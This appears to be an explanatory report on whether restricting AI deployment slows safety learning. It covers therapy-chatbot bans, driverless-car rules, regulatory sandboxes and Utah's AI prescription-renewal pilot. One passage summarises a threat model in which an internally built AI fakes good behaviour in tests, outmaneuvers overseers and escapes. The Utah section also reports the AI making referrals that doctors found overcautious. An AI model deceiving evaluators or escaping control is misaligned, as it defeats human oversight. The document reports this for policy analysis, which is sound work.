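# Does restricting AI deployment slow the learning that makes AI safer?

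## What deployment teaches about safety, and what a restriction takes away

Deployment is the use of an AI system on real tasks where its outputs affect people, such as driving a passenger across town or answering someone in distress through a chatbot. Governments sometimes respond to the risks with role restrictions, which are laws or rules that bar AI from a job or decision, or require a human in that role. Several American states and cities passed or debated such rules for therapists and taxi drivers in 2025 and 2026.

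A restriction prevents harm by preventing use, but use is also one of the ways developers find out what is wrong with a system. From here on, safety learning means finding a system's failures, measuring how often they occur, and repairing them. If most of that work depends on deployment, a rule that keeps AI out of a role today may leave it less reliable when it is eventually allowed in. The rule does little to slow safety learning if most of the work can happen elsewhere.

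### Four things that use can teach

Driverless cars are the clearest example because they have been on public roads for years and their mistakes are easy to see. The largest American operator in this report's sources is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

Deployment can reveal failures that engineers did not think to test for. Hughes (2026), in *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*, mentions cars that blocked emergency responders and cars that drove through the middle of a police stop. Someone could have put a police stop into a simulator beforehand, but only by thinking of it first, whereas driving on real streets exposed the problem without anyone having to anticipate it.

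Use can also show how often a failure occurs, but that takes far more driving. In New York City, Waymo tested eight cars with a safety specialist behind the wheel and reported no collisions, according to THE CITY's *Waymo’s Robot Car Testing Ends in NYC After Permits Expire* (2026). Eight cars could be safer than human drivers, or a fair bit worse, and still have no collisions over some months. Elsewhere, the company had 170 million miles of fully autonomous driving to draw on, and its spokesperson said its rate of serious-injury and fatal crashes was 92% below the human rate in the places where it operates. Sam Schwartz, a former New York traffic commissioner, told the same outlet that such figures need truly independent studies behind them. That doubt is reasonable, but eight supervised cars could not have produced a comparable figure, whoever did the counting.

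Deployment also shows whether a repair works. Hughes notes that Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses even after a supposed fix. A developer that stopped driving after shipping the fix would have gone on believing it worked.

Finally, people and institutions adapt to a system, and use shows how. New York's taxi regulator does not allow driverless cabs, but its commissioner told Khalifeh (2026), in *Autonomous Tesla Cybercabs hit the streets of New York City*, that it is closely watching other cities for effects on congestion, emergency management and driver pay, as well as on safety. Much of this lies outside the software, so no test of the software alone would bring it out. (The regulator is also learning from places that have allowed what New York has not, which will matter further on.)

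These four are worth separating because a testing method can be good at one and nearly useless at another. A single afternoon's drive may reveal a failure no one had imagined, but it won't show whether that failure happens every thousand miles or every ten million.

### Illinois: no AI in the therapist's chair

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* has been in force since August 2025. Its stated purpose is to protect people seeking therapy from unqualified providers, "including unregulated artificial intelligence systems". Nobody may offer therapy to the public in Illinois, over the internet or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional, in turn, may not let AI do any of four things:

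- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- interact directly with clients in any form of therapeutic communication;
- generate recommendations or treatment plans without the professional's review and approval;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The Act still allows AI to handle scheduling and billing, keep records and therapy notes, look for trends in anonymized data under a professional's review, and find referrals. If AI assists with a recorded or transcribed session in this way, the client must receive written notice and give consent. IDFPR, the state department that licenses these professions, can investigate suspected violations, and fines run up to $10,000 per violation (IDFPR, 2025). Legislators passed the Act unanimously.

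The law remains in place. President Trump warned states against regulating AI in late 2025, but six months later *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) reported that Illinois and other states were increasingly doing so. In November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Illinois alongside Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

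The Act has no exemption for research or pilots, and no expiry date. A developer can still test a chatbot on actors or invented patients, since neither is a member of the public receiving therapy, but cannot run a trial in which the AI talks to real clients. The Act's plain wording also seems to prohibit one of the least risky ways to learn about a therapy system, a trial in which the AI only listens. Suppose a therapist lets a system follow sessions and write down what it would have advised, and nobody acts on the advice. This exposes the client to very little risk, but the system would be generating recommendations that no one approves, and it could hardly avoid detecting mental states, which the Act forbids with no allowance for later review. A court might read the provisions more narrowly.

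The Act also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A general-purpose chatbot may or may not qualify, but people can still confide in one. If they do, the use that remains will have no clinician present to notice when a conversation goes wrong.

### New York: a hand on the wheel

New York's restriction on driverless cars is much older than the cars and was not written with AI in mind. According to the New York State Senate's *Control of steering mechanism* page, anyone operating a motor vehicle must keep at least one hand or prosthetic device on the steering mechanism whenever the vehicle is moving, which prevents AI from taking over the driver's job.

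New York has allowed exemptions for testing since 2017. The original conditions included a licensed driver in the seat, a $5 million insurance policy and a report to the Commissioner of Motor Vehicles (Mass Transit, *Governor Cuomo Announces Autonomous Vehicle Testing to Begin in New York State*). In New York City, a company needs a second permit from the transportation department, and someone must be present and ready to take control while the technology is running (NYC DOT, *Autonomous Vehicles in New York City*). Waymo's permit covered its eight cars in Manhattan south of 112th Street and part of Brooklyn. Companies can seek exemptions for testing but cannot launch a commercial robotaxi service (WGY, *Hochul Removes Self-Driving Car Expansion From State Budget*, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing some driverless service outside the city but withdrew the plan in February 2026.

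Waymo's permits lapsed at the end of March. The New York State Assembly later published a budget bill that extended the testing law to April 1, 2028, so supervised testing is at least legally possible again. In September, Khalifeh found Waymo still collecting data in the city with the self-driving feature off.

The permission to test has an expiry date but the prohibition does not, so if legislators do nothing, the testing will end, and so will the learning that comes from it.

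Other places have considered laws written specifically to require a human driver. Minneapolis came closest to enacting one. Its ordinance would have required "safety monitors" in driverless taxis, paid at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Americans are so concerned about autonomous vehicles*). The city council approved it on October 1, 2026, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it (Longworth, 2026, *Minneapolis Mayor on robotaxi regulation veto*). Two weeks later the council failed to override him (FOX 9, 2026, *Driverless rideshares*).

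The effect of the Minneapolis ordinance on learning is less obvious than in Illinois. Waymo was already testing there with a person in the driver's seat and no passengers, and the ordinance would have left that alone. It would even have allowed a paid taxi service in which the software drove and a human monitor watched, so unknown failures would still have turned up. But each time a monitor grabbed the wheel, nobody would have learned how the episode would have ended otherwise, and passengers and police would have had no practice in dealing with an empty driver's seat. Waymo called the proposal a de facto ban, and Hughes agreed that paying a human in every car could make the city not worth serving. That expense could have ended most of the learning that the ordinance permitted.

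Safety was only part of the motive for the rule, and Hughes judged that protecting drivers' jobs was the larger part. Someone who supports the rule to protect jobs could accept that it slows safety learning and still support it.

### From a ban to open release

Illinois and New York both keep a human in the role, but they allow very different amounts of testing. The options between banning a system and releasing it to everyone are roughly as follows.

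| Option | What happens | Who is exposed to the system's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | Nobody may use the system for the purpose at all. In the strictest version, research stops too. | Nobody |
| Laboratory tests | Developers run the system on invented, simulated or stored cases. | Nobody outside the test |
| Shadow mode | The system runs on live inputs. Staff record its outputs, and nobody acts on them. In medicine this is a silent trial. | Almost nobody, though the system does see real people's data |
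| Regulatory sandbox | A regulator lets a firm test a product under supervision, for a limited time and with some rules relaxed. | Whoever the regulator agrees to include |
| Limited pilot | The system is in real use with real effects, confined to a small number of users, places or cases. | The people in the pilot and those around them |
| Open release | Anyone may use the system, within the general law. | Everyone |

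The order is only approximate. A firm can run a pilot inside a sandbox, since a sandbox is a legal arrangement and a pilot is an amount of use. New York's supervised testing doesn't fit any one category either. It is more than shadow mode because the car steers through traffic, but a human stands ready to undo what it does. Waymo's later drives in the city, with the self-driving off, are at most shadow mode and may only be collecting data for the laboratory.

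### Delay and closure

Some rules delay all use until a condition is met, and others close off one role or place while use continues elsewhere. Boston councilors combined both in an October 2025 proposal. According to Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025), no self-driving car could operate in the city until officials had completed a study and settled other permit requirements, which is a delay, at least within Boston. After that, the cars could run only with a human safety operator inside, which closes off driverless operation there with no end date.

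A delay raises the question of what anyone learns while waiting. Boston's study was to examine the effects on ride-share drivers' employment, so even an excellent study might have left the city knowing no more about how the cars fail. A closure raises a different worry, because the software keeps improving elsewhere but those improvements may not fit the place or role that stayed closed.

Closures can also be narrower than they sound. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.3669* would bar autonomous vehicles from carrying passengers or goods without a human safety operator, but the clause doesn't require one for empty test drives. A companion bill in the state senate, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to the safety of autonomous vehicles* (2025), was still in committee in June 2026. A place can stay closed without a new law. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Thousands of Angry Drivers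 Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* that, after labor groups objected, Massachusetts officials dropped a provision that would have legalized driverless ride services.

### What a restriction costs

The safety learning lost to a restriction is what open use would have taught, minus what developers can still learn by the means the rule permits and whatever carries over from use in other places and roles. The loss also excludes lessons that nobody would have acted on, because a failure report that leads to no repair doesn't make AI safer.

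Waymo's time in New York shows how much can hang on one of these subtractions. The company's spokesperson told THE CITY that its testing there shared "strong foundational similarities" with its operations in San Francisco and elsewhere. Schwartz held that New York is unlike any other place in the country, with its aggressive pedestrians, its large senior population and its e-bikes doing 30 miles an hour. Each view cuts in an awkward direction. If Waymo is right, there is good reason to trust the cars in New York, and for the same reason keeping them out costs little learning, since San Francisco teaches most of it. If Schwartz is right, the record from other cities is less reassuring, but then only New York's streets can teach what is missing, and the restriction costs more. (Waymo declined to share any findings from its months of testing, which might have helped to settle it.)

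There are three main positions on how restrictions affect this learning. The first is that AI becomes safe mainly through use, so restrictions tend to make it less safe later on. The best-known version is OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and using what is learned from each release to make the next one safer. The second is that developers can get most of the learning from sandboxes, shadow mode and limited pilots, and should do so before wider release. The third is that some harms are too large, too slow or too hard to undo to be learned from in this way, so a restriction can be right even when it means losing some learning. Judging any rule fully would also mean weighing the harm it prevents in the meantime, and other aims such as protecting jobs.

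## The case that AI becomes safe mainly through use

The general argument is older than today's AI. Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, made it in *Searching for Safety* (1988), a book about hazards such as industrial chemicals and nuclear power. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, applies a version of it to its own models. Researchers at RAND, a nonprofit research organization, have tried to estimate how many lives are at stake with driverless cars.

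### Trial and error

Wildavsky contrasted two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting harms and preventing them. Resilience means letting people try things, accepting that some trials will go wrong, and getting good at noticing failures and recovering from them. He thought governments relied far too much on anticipation and had come to apply a standard he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without first showing that it will do no harm.

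That standard undermines itself because it blocks the trials that would have to supply much of the evidence of safety. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) argued that more study beforehand doesn't solve the problem. Anyone who must prove that no harm will occur has to rule out an endless list of things that might go wrong, which is much longer than the list of things that have. First models are rarely reliable, he wrote, and they get safer as experience exposes the bugs. Fewer trials mean fewer mistakes to learn from, so more errors remain. He was certain that the steam engine would have failed a demand for proof in advance.

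Caution can also do harm, since blocking one risk often pushes people towards another. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review of the book, gives the example of nuclear power, where blocking it leads people to burn more coal and wood. Similarly, if AI is barred from a role, a human may do the job badly, or a client may find no therapist at all.

Wildavsky also held that a society stays safe only if its parts take risks. This requires dividing the danger among many small trials, so that one failure doesn't cause the others to fail. Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, called this division critical because large, tightly connected systems are prone to accidents in which failures combine. Shared software also makes trials less separate. Ten thousand cars running the same program are closer to one large trial than to ten thousand small ones because they all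 share its flaws, although a repair can also reach all of them.

Wildavsky preferred anticipation to trial and error where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. In the 1979 letter he favored guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms, and he would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy supply. *Risk and Safety*, a summary he wrote with Adam Wildavsky, lists what a regulator has to know for anticipation to work: what the harm would be, how probable it is, and whether an effective remedy exists. A role restriction could meet that standard if it targeted a failure that legislators could describe. But a rule that keeps AI out of a whole job also covers failures nobody has thought of, and in Wildavsky's view only use will reveal those.

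Short agreed that people can gain much vital knowledge only through trials and use, but thought Wildavsky overstated their benefits. Many hazards that look new are old ones that scientists only recently detected, and health improved partly because governments actively monitored it. Learning from errors therefore requires someone to look for them. Short also doubted that companies' short-term interests favor this kind of learning, and objected that adding up total benefits ignores fairness to people hurt by others' errors.

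### OpenAI's continuous path

OpenAI's version of this argument depends on how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI might reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well as people can.

OpenAI now sees AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. If that is right, developers can learn from each system about the next, which is the reasoning behind iterative deployment. On this view, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI instead went from solving toy problems to changing the world in one jump, developers could learn little from today's systems about the one that made the jump. They could only practice by treating modest systems as though they were dangerous, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early language model that it at first declined to release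 for fear of malicious use.

OpenAI expects iterative deployment to expose flaws in its models and also to introduce the technology to society gradually, so that people and institutions can adjust. OpenAI was writing about model releases, but the same reasoning applies to rules that keep AI out of particular jobs. If Illinois kept AI out of therapy for ten years and then allowed it, the state's therapists would have to adjust to many generations of model changes at once, which is the kind of sudden jump that gradual release is meant to avoid.

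The case for learning through use depends on each AI system resembling the next. OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models or different training methods are useful but not definitive. It also says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it would probably test the model in secure settings, and might limit it to trusted users or release only the tools that the AI had developed. This is close to the view that developers should learn by limited means first, so the two camps disagree more about when to hold a system back than about whether to do so.

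*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a reply by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, agreed that iterative deployment helps for now, with proper precautions, but doubted that AI progress is continuous. Mowshowitz thought the OpenAI models GPT-3, GPT-4 and o1 were each plausibly a jump. He expected the most important jumps to come later, when safety methods stop working. He thought failures would probably become far more dangerous at the same time, since greater capability is a cause of both.

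Mowshowitz also read the GPT-2 episode differently. He argued that although the fears look silly now, nobody knew that then, and holding the model back let OpenAI test them while it could still turn the model off. He thought staged release can work well only if the developer uses the stages partly to find out when to stop. He also objected that ChatGPT's release set off a rush of money and attention into AI, a problem that has little to do with continuity. If a release speeds up development of the next system as well as the learning, developers may have less time to apply what they learn.

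### RAND and the nearly perfect car

Kalra (2017), in *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, told Congress that a human driver's mistake typically teaches only that driver, whereas developers can use one driverless car's mistake to improve the software in every car. Tesla calls this fleet learning. A rule requiring driverless cars to be nearly perfect before wide use could therefore keep them from reaching that standard in any practical time frame, because they would miss the driving they need to improve.

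Kalra's evidence that this was already happening was fairly weak. Google's test cars needed a human to take over about once every 600 miles in late 2014 and once every 2,800 miles a year later, but she cautioned that such handovers are difficult to use as a measure of safety. Because the cars had a human on hand to take over, the improvement supports supervised testing at least as much as open use.

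Airbags were a better example. In 1977 the federal road safety agency estimated that they would save about 9,000 lives a year. Three decades later the real figure was between 2,000 and 3,000, partly because far more people had started wearing seat belts, which few had expected. Early airbags had to inflate hard enough to protect an unbelted adult man. The agency counted 291 deaths from airbags between 1990 and July 2008, most of them caused by that force. Small women, the elderly and children were especially at risk. Kalra said the technology improved partly because of the lives lost to early versions. This is trial and error much as Wildavsky described it, and it also illustrates Short's complaint about fairness, since the children had no say in the trial.

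Later in 2017, Kalra and her colleague David Groves estimated how many lives would be lost by waiting for safer driverless cars. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing the cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They examined 500 scenarios, varying factors such as how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much Americans drive. In the long run, waiting never saved more lives. The results ranged from about the same number of deaths under either policy to more than half a million additional deaths from waiting.

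RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) illustrates the result with two scenarios. In the first, the cars go on sale in 2020 at 10% safer than humans, become nearly perfect (about 90% safer) by 2035, and account for 80% of miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect, in 2040. People then adopt them faster, and they account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

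None of this shows that use makes cars safer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, are explicit that their model does not predict how fast safety improves. The user enters that as an assumption, and the model works out how many people would die. Running 500 scenarios shows that the conclusion survives many different assumptions about learning, but it can't show which assumption is right. Waiting came closest to matching early entry when the cars improved rapidly without widespread use, and *The Enemy of Good* calls those conditions implausible. Someone who thinks developers can learn most of what they need from limited trials believes in more or less exactly those conditions. (The economist Joshua Gans has since built a formal model around whether learning requires adoption.)

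The headline figures also combine two benefits. Deploying the cars earlier replaces human drivers sooner, which saves lives even if the cars never improve. The cars also improve sooner, becoming nearly perfect in 2035 instead of 2040, and only this second benefit comes from safety learning.

A rough calculation can separate them. It assumes that 52,000 people a year would die on American roads without driverless cars, a figure chosen to fit RAND's totals. It also assumes that adoption and safety both rise linearly, with adoption leveling off at 80% of miles driven.

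| Scenario | Cars go on sale | Cars are nearly perfect | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sale, and use speeds up learning | 2020 | 2035 | 1,090,000 |
| Early sale, but use teaches nothing extra | 2020 | 2040 | 1,070,000 |
| Sale only when nearly perfect, with learning as fast as in use | 2035 | 2035 | 750,000 |
| Sale only when nearly perfect, with slower learning | 2040 | 2040 | 560,000 |

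The top and bottom rows are RAND's two scenarios, and the results come close to its totals. If cars already on sale had learned no faster than cars kept off the market, about 24,000 more people would have died, out of a gap of some 530,000 deaths. Learning matters more under the strict rule because slow learning prolongs the wait. Reaching near-perfection five years sooner would save about 190,000 lives. Either way, nearly two-thirds or more of the gap comes from putting a car that is already safer on the road earlier.

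This limits how far RAND's result applies to AI in other jobs. The larger benefit exists only if the system already does better than the human it replaces, and Kalra had told Congress that there was no proven, practical way to establish this for cars before widespread use. She also mentioned a bolder argument for allowing cars on the road while they are still worse than the average driver, so that they improve faster. The safety case for doing so depends entirely on learning, and RAND's model assumes the rate of that learning.

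Kalra did not conclude that regulators should admit the cars at the first opportunity. In RAND's article she warned that a crash involving even a relatively safe car could provoke a backlash that halts the industry, which might cost more lives than anything else. She put the right answer somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the full report as favoring a similar middle ground. If she is right about the backlash, one bad crash could cost more learning than a cautious rule would. (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and stated that neither he nor his employers had any influence on the report.)

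The projection is also nine years old. No driverless car was on sale to consumers by the end of 2020, and companies built taxi fleets in selected cities instead. If Waymo's reported 92% reduction in serious crashes holds up, its cars reached roughly the "nearly perfect" level within 170 million miles, less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. Those miles were real use, so they support part of the argument, but they are far less than the widespread use RAND had in mind.

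### When only the company has the model

By mid-2026 the argument had taken a new form, because AI companies were using models internally that the public could not access. *Beware delaying public deployment*, posted in about late June on a blog of the AI Futures Project, warns against holding back public release while internal use continues. The AI Futures Project is the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI escapes human control. A few weeks later, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wanted to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040.

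The post is mainly about an AI taking over, either for its own ends or on behalf of a few people. It describes a loop in which a company uses a model internally, including for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. The company then releases the successor. If the successor doesn't take over, the company uses it internally too, and the loop repeats.

In this story the catastrophe follows a public release, but the author thinks a safety check at release would come too late. The successor's goals depend on the goals of the model that built it inside the company. If that model's goals were already wrong, the successor may be able to fake good behavior in tests, outmaneuver the people trying to stop its release, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it anyway.

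Delaying release also keeps people outside the company from learning. Officials and the public react to the AI they can see, and if that is months behind what the company has, they may react too late. Public release also spreads power more widely and gives outside safety researchers better models to study and work with. A company could get some of these benefits by giving access to selected researchers, policymakers and businesses. The author guesses that such limited access misses most of the benefit, because full release does more to show what a model can do and to make society aware of it. That guess is more convincing about awareness than about finding faults, since a few hundred skilled testers might find a great many faults but can't give the wider public experience of using the model.

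*Beware delaying public deployment* was a response to Anthropic's delay in releasing its model Claude Mythos. Anthropic had begun using a first version internally on February 24, 2026, and four months later had still not released it to the public. The author saw no significant risk of global catastrophe from Mythos and tentatively thought that Anthropic should have released it soon after training. The author was also wary of laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish risk assessments before they release a frontier model, because duties tied to release can widen the gap between internal and public deployment.

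Restricting the roles AI can fill creates a much narrower knowledge gap than withholding a model does. People in Illinois can still use a current chatbot to write code or plan a trip, so they have some idea of what AI can do. The state learns less about how AI performs as a therapist, but the developer can't use it in that job there either and so has no private lead in that knowledge. The post's argument is therefore strongest against rules that delay a whole model, and gives much less reason to object to a rule like Illinois's.

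The author lists several reasons the argument might be wrong. One is that public release could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The author thinks delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, has unclear effects over roughly one to five years, and is likely but not certain to do harm in the long run. Keeping the public's models permanently well behind the best ones might even be the best protection against misuse for some years, since defenders would always have the better models. But this would be expensive and take discipline, and society might be unprepared if the public suddenly gained access to much more capable models.

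*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the biggest drawback of release may be that it speeds up AI research everywhere. Competitors can use a public model to do their own research or train their systems on its outputs, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. The author currently guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh this drawback. For models nearly able to automate AI research, the author recommends that companies release a model publicly before using it for their own research, which reverses the usual order.

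The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In his models of when to develop superintelligence, the best course is often to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before full deployment, although he warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good. The post's author objects to a pause at that point unless work inside the company also slows down.

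The author concedes that delaying public release could be worthwhile as a first step towards slowing development itself, but says that people who support delays for that reason should admit it, at least to themselves.

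## The case for learning first in sandboxes and staged releases

Wildavsky's case for trial and error leaves open how large a trial has to be. People who favor sandboxes and staged releases agree that use teaches things no study can, but they want exposure to grow in steps, with each step waiting on the evidence from the one before. Suppose an AI system has a fault that harms one patient in a hundred. Tried on 250 patients, it would harm two or three. Released to 100,000, it could harm a thousand before anyone worked out what was wrong. The economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles have modeled a two-stage policy of this kind, in which a limited trial comes before the decision on full release. (Small steps are much worse at catching rare faults, which may not occur even once among 250 people.)

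A staged release differs from a slow launch only if someone decides at each stage whether to continue and is willing to stop. A regulator makes that decision in a sandbox, but for language models it has mostly been left to the developer.

### From application to exit

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by August 2, 2026, alone or jointly with other states. The EU has since amended the act. Under the 2024 text, the national authority has three months to answer a developer's application. If it accepts, they agree on a plan for what the developer will test, how, under what conditions and for how long. The authority then supervises and gives guidance, and it can suspend the testing if it finds a serious risk that the developer cannot reduce.

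At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the results and what both sides learned. The developer can use the report as evidence that its product complies with the Act, which may speed up approval. The public sees the report only if both the developer and the authority agree, so the developer's rivals may never hear about a failure it found.

The Act still applies in the sandbox. Developers remain liable for any damage they cause, but authorities cannot fine them for breaches if they follow the plan and the guidance in good faith.

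The Act also lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Once the authority approves a developer's plan, testing can last up to six months, with one possible extension of six more. The people involved must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This last condition prevents many of the worst harms during testing, but it does so by excluding the uses in which those harms would show up.

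Finance has the longest record with sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one in 2016 that let firms try new products on a limited number of real customers. The best-known evaluation, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms outside. Their chance of raising any capital rose by half, and they were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

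None of this measures safety, because a firm can satisfy its investors and stay in business for years while selling a product that harms its customers, and the researchers did not count those harms. The regulator has said that the sandbox helped it build consumer safeguards into new products, which is plausible, but this is its account of its own scheme. The British record is therefore decent evidence that sandboxes help new firms, but almost no evidence either way on whether they make products safer.

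### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's experiment is more informative because the state wrote safety checks into the contract and has published some of the results. Since 2024, the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has been able to temporarily waive rules for companies that want to test an AI product. It did so for Doctronic, whose chatbot renews prescriptions, a job the law otherwise reserves for licensed professionals.

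The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title, covers 192 drugs. Some are as mild as vitamin E and melatonin, but the list also includes antidepressants, birth control, and blood thinners such as apixaban. Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Doctronic also left out all injectable drugs as a precaution, its co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

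A patient first proves who they are and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system looks for a more recent prescription in a national database, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses and overdue lab tests. If everything fits the guidelines, it sends the renewal to a pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise it passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

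Human checking thins out in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 250 | Every decision, before the prescription reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Some checking therefore continues throughout the pilot. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 decisions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare described a second phase in which the company checks only 10% of cases, but the contract contains neither rule. The contract's drug list has nine classes, so reviewing 250 decisions in each would mean 2,250 reviews, far more than in phase 1 as written, which averages little more than one patient per drug.

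The contract also lists what to measure in each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before it moves to the next phase, which leaves the judgment to officials.

Every month Doctronic has to tell the state how many requests the AI accepted and denied, how often doctors agreed, and what users complained about, along with a random sample of redacted cases. It must also report any harm to a patient's health "of which Participant becomes aware". But a patient who has a bad reaction and goes to an emergency room may never tell Doctronic, and then the harm is missing from the data.

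### What Utah has found

About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic's analyses rated the risk as minor to moderate at worst in cases where the AI and the supervising doctors disagreed. An outside team hired to attack the system found potential weaknesses when users try to trick it. The office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

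Results from the first five months came out in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah’s AI prescribing pilot* report that, of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72. The reviewing doctor agreed straight away on roughly 65 of those and wanted more information, such as a lab result, on the other six or seven. After a second doctor reviewed that group, about two remained that neither doctor would approve with the information the AI had gathered. The AI referred the other 28 requests to a doctor, who thought about nine of the referrals were overcautious. The state said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and was in no hurry to reduce it.

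These numbers are encouraging but have limits. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has since begun an independent review. The doctors also relied on information the AI had collected, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might have missed it too and approved the renewal. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved, so second opinions could only raise the score. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. That is a sensible comparison for judgment calls, but it doesn't measure how patients fared.

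More importantly, all of these results come from phase 1, when a doctor checked the AI's renewals before they went to the pharmacy. In phase 3, most of the six or seven renewals that a doctor would have queried would go through. The later phases are meant to show whether that would hurt anyone.

They have been slow to arrive. The contract ran for 12 months from October 24, 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year, but the system went live only in January. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing every order and that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Either fewer than 250 patients had gone through the system in six months, or the state had not yet let it advance to the next phase. The second would reflect well on the safeguards. In either case, a year is a short time to learn about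 all three phases.

The pilot has still led to some fixes. The state's slides show one drug removed from the permitted list, clearer terms on who is liable, and stricter rules on health records and continuity of care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the AI should have to see a patient's existing records before renewing a prescription. The pilot gave officials a reason to settle that question, though they could have thought of it without one.

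### Who was left out, and what comes after

The pilot's strongest critics have been doctors. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact, and 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the program. They argued that renewing a prescription takes clinical judgment about doses, side effects and interactions. The state refused, saying that a doctor was already reviewing every decision. It also said that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that it had adopted many of their suggestions. The two sides have since formed a joint working group.

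The state's answer was a good one for phase 1, but by design it will stop applying. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that pilots like this turn continuous human review into occasional review. Supporters of staging would say this is intended, since review should shrink as evidence builds up. But that works only if the evidence comes from the same system. Doctronic's proposal promises to feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training, and the company's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more renewals. Both are forms of learning, though not necessarily about safety, and they mean that the AI running with light supervision in phase 3 may differ from the one that doctors checked in phase 1.

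In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, the health law scholar Michelle Mello (2026) credited the pilot with meaningful safeguards. According to TechTarget's summary, she also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted product with less scrutiny than the original received.

The state's program has widened too. Another company, Legion, can use AI to renew some psychiatric medications. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the AI must hand the patient to a human immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, among other things. In October 2026 the state added three more pilots, including one for first-time acne prescriptions (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). Doctronic's AI may not issue first prescriptions. The new pilots could eventually run without human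 review, according to Vaidya's *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (2026).

A harsh reading is that Utah moved on to harder tasks before publishing any results from unsupervised renewals. A kinder one is that each pilot begins with its own checks, and that the state has learned something about running them. According to the headline of Stevens (2026), *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, the October pilots come with outside evaluators, whereas the state arranged an independent review of Doctronic's pilot only after it had begun.

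### Language models, a few users at a time

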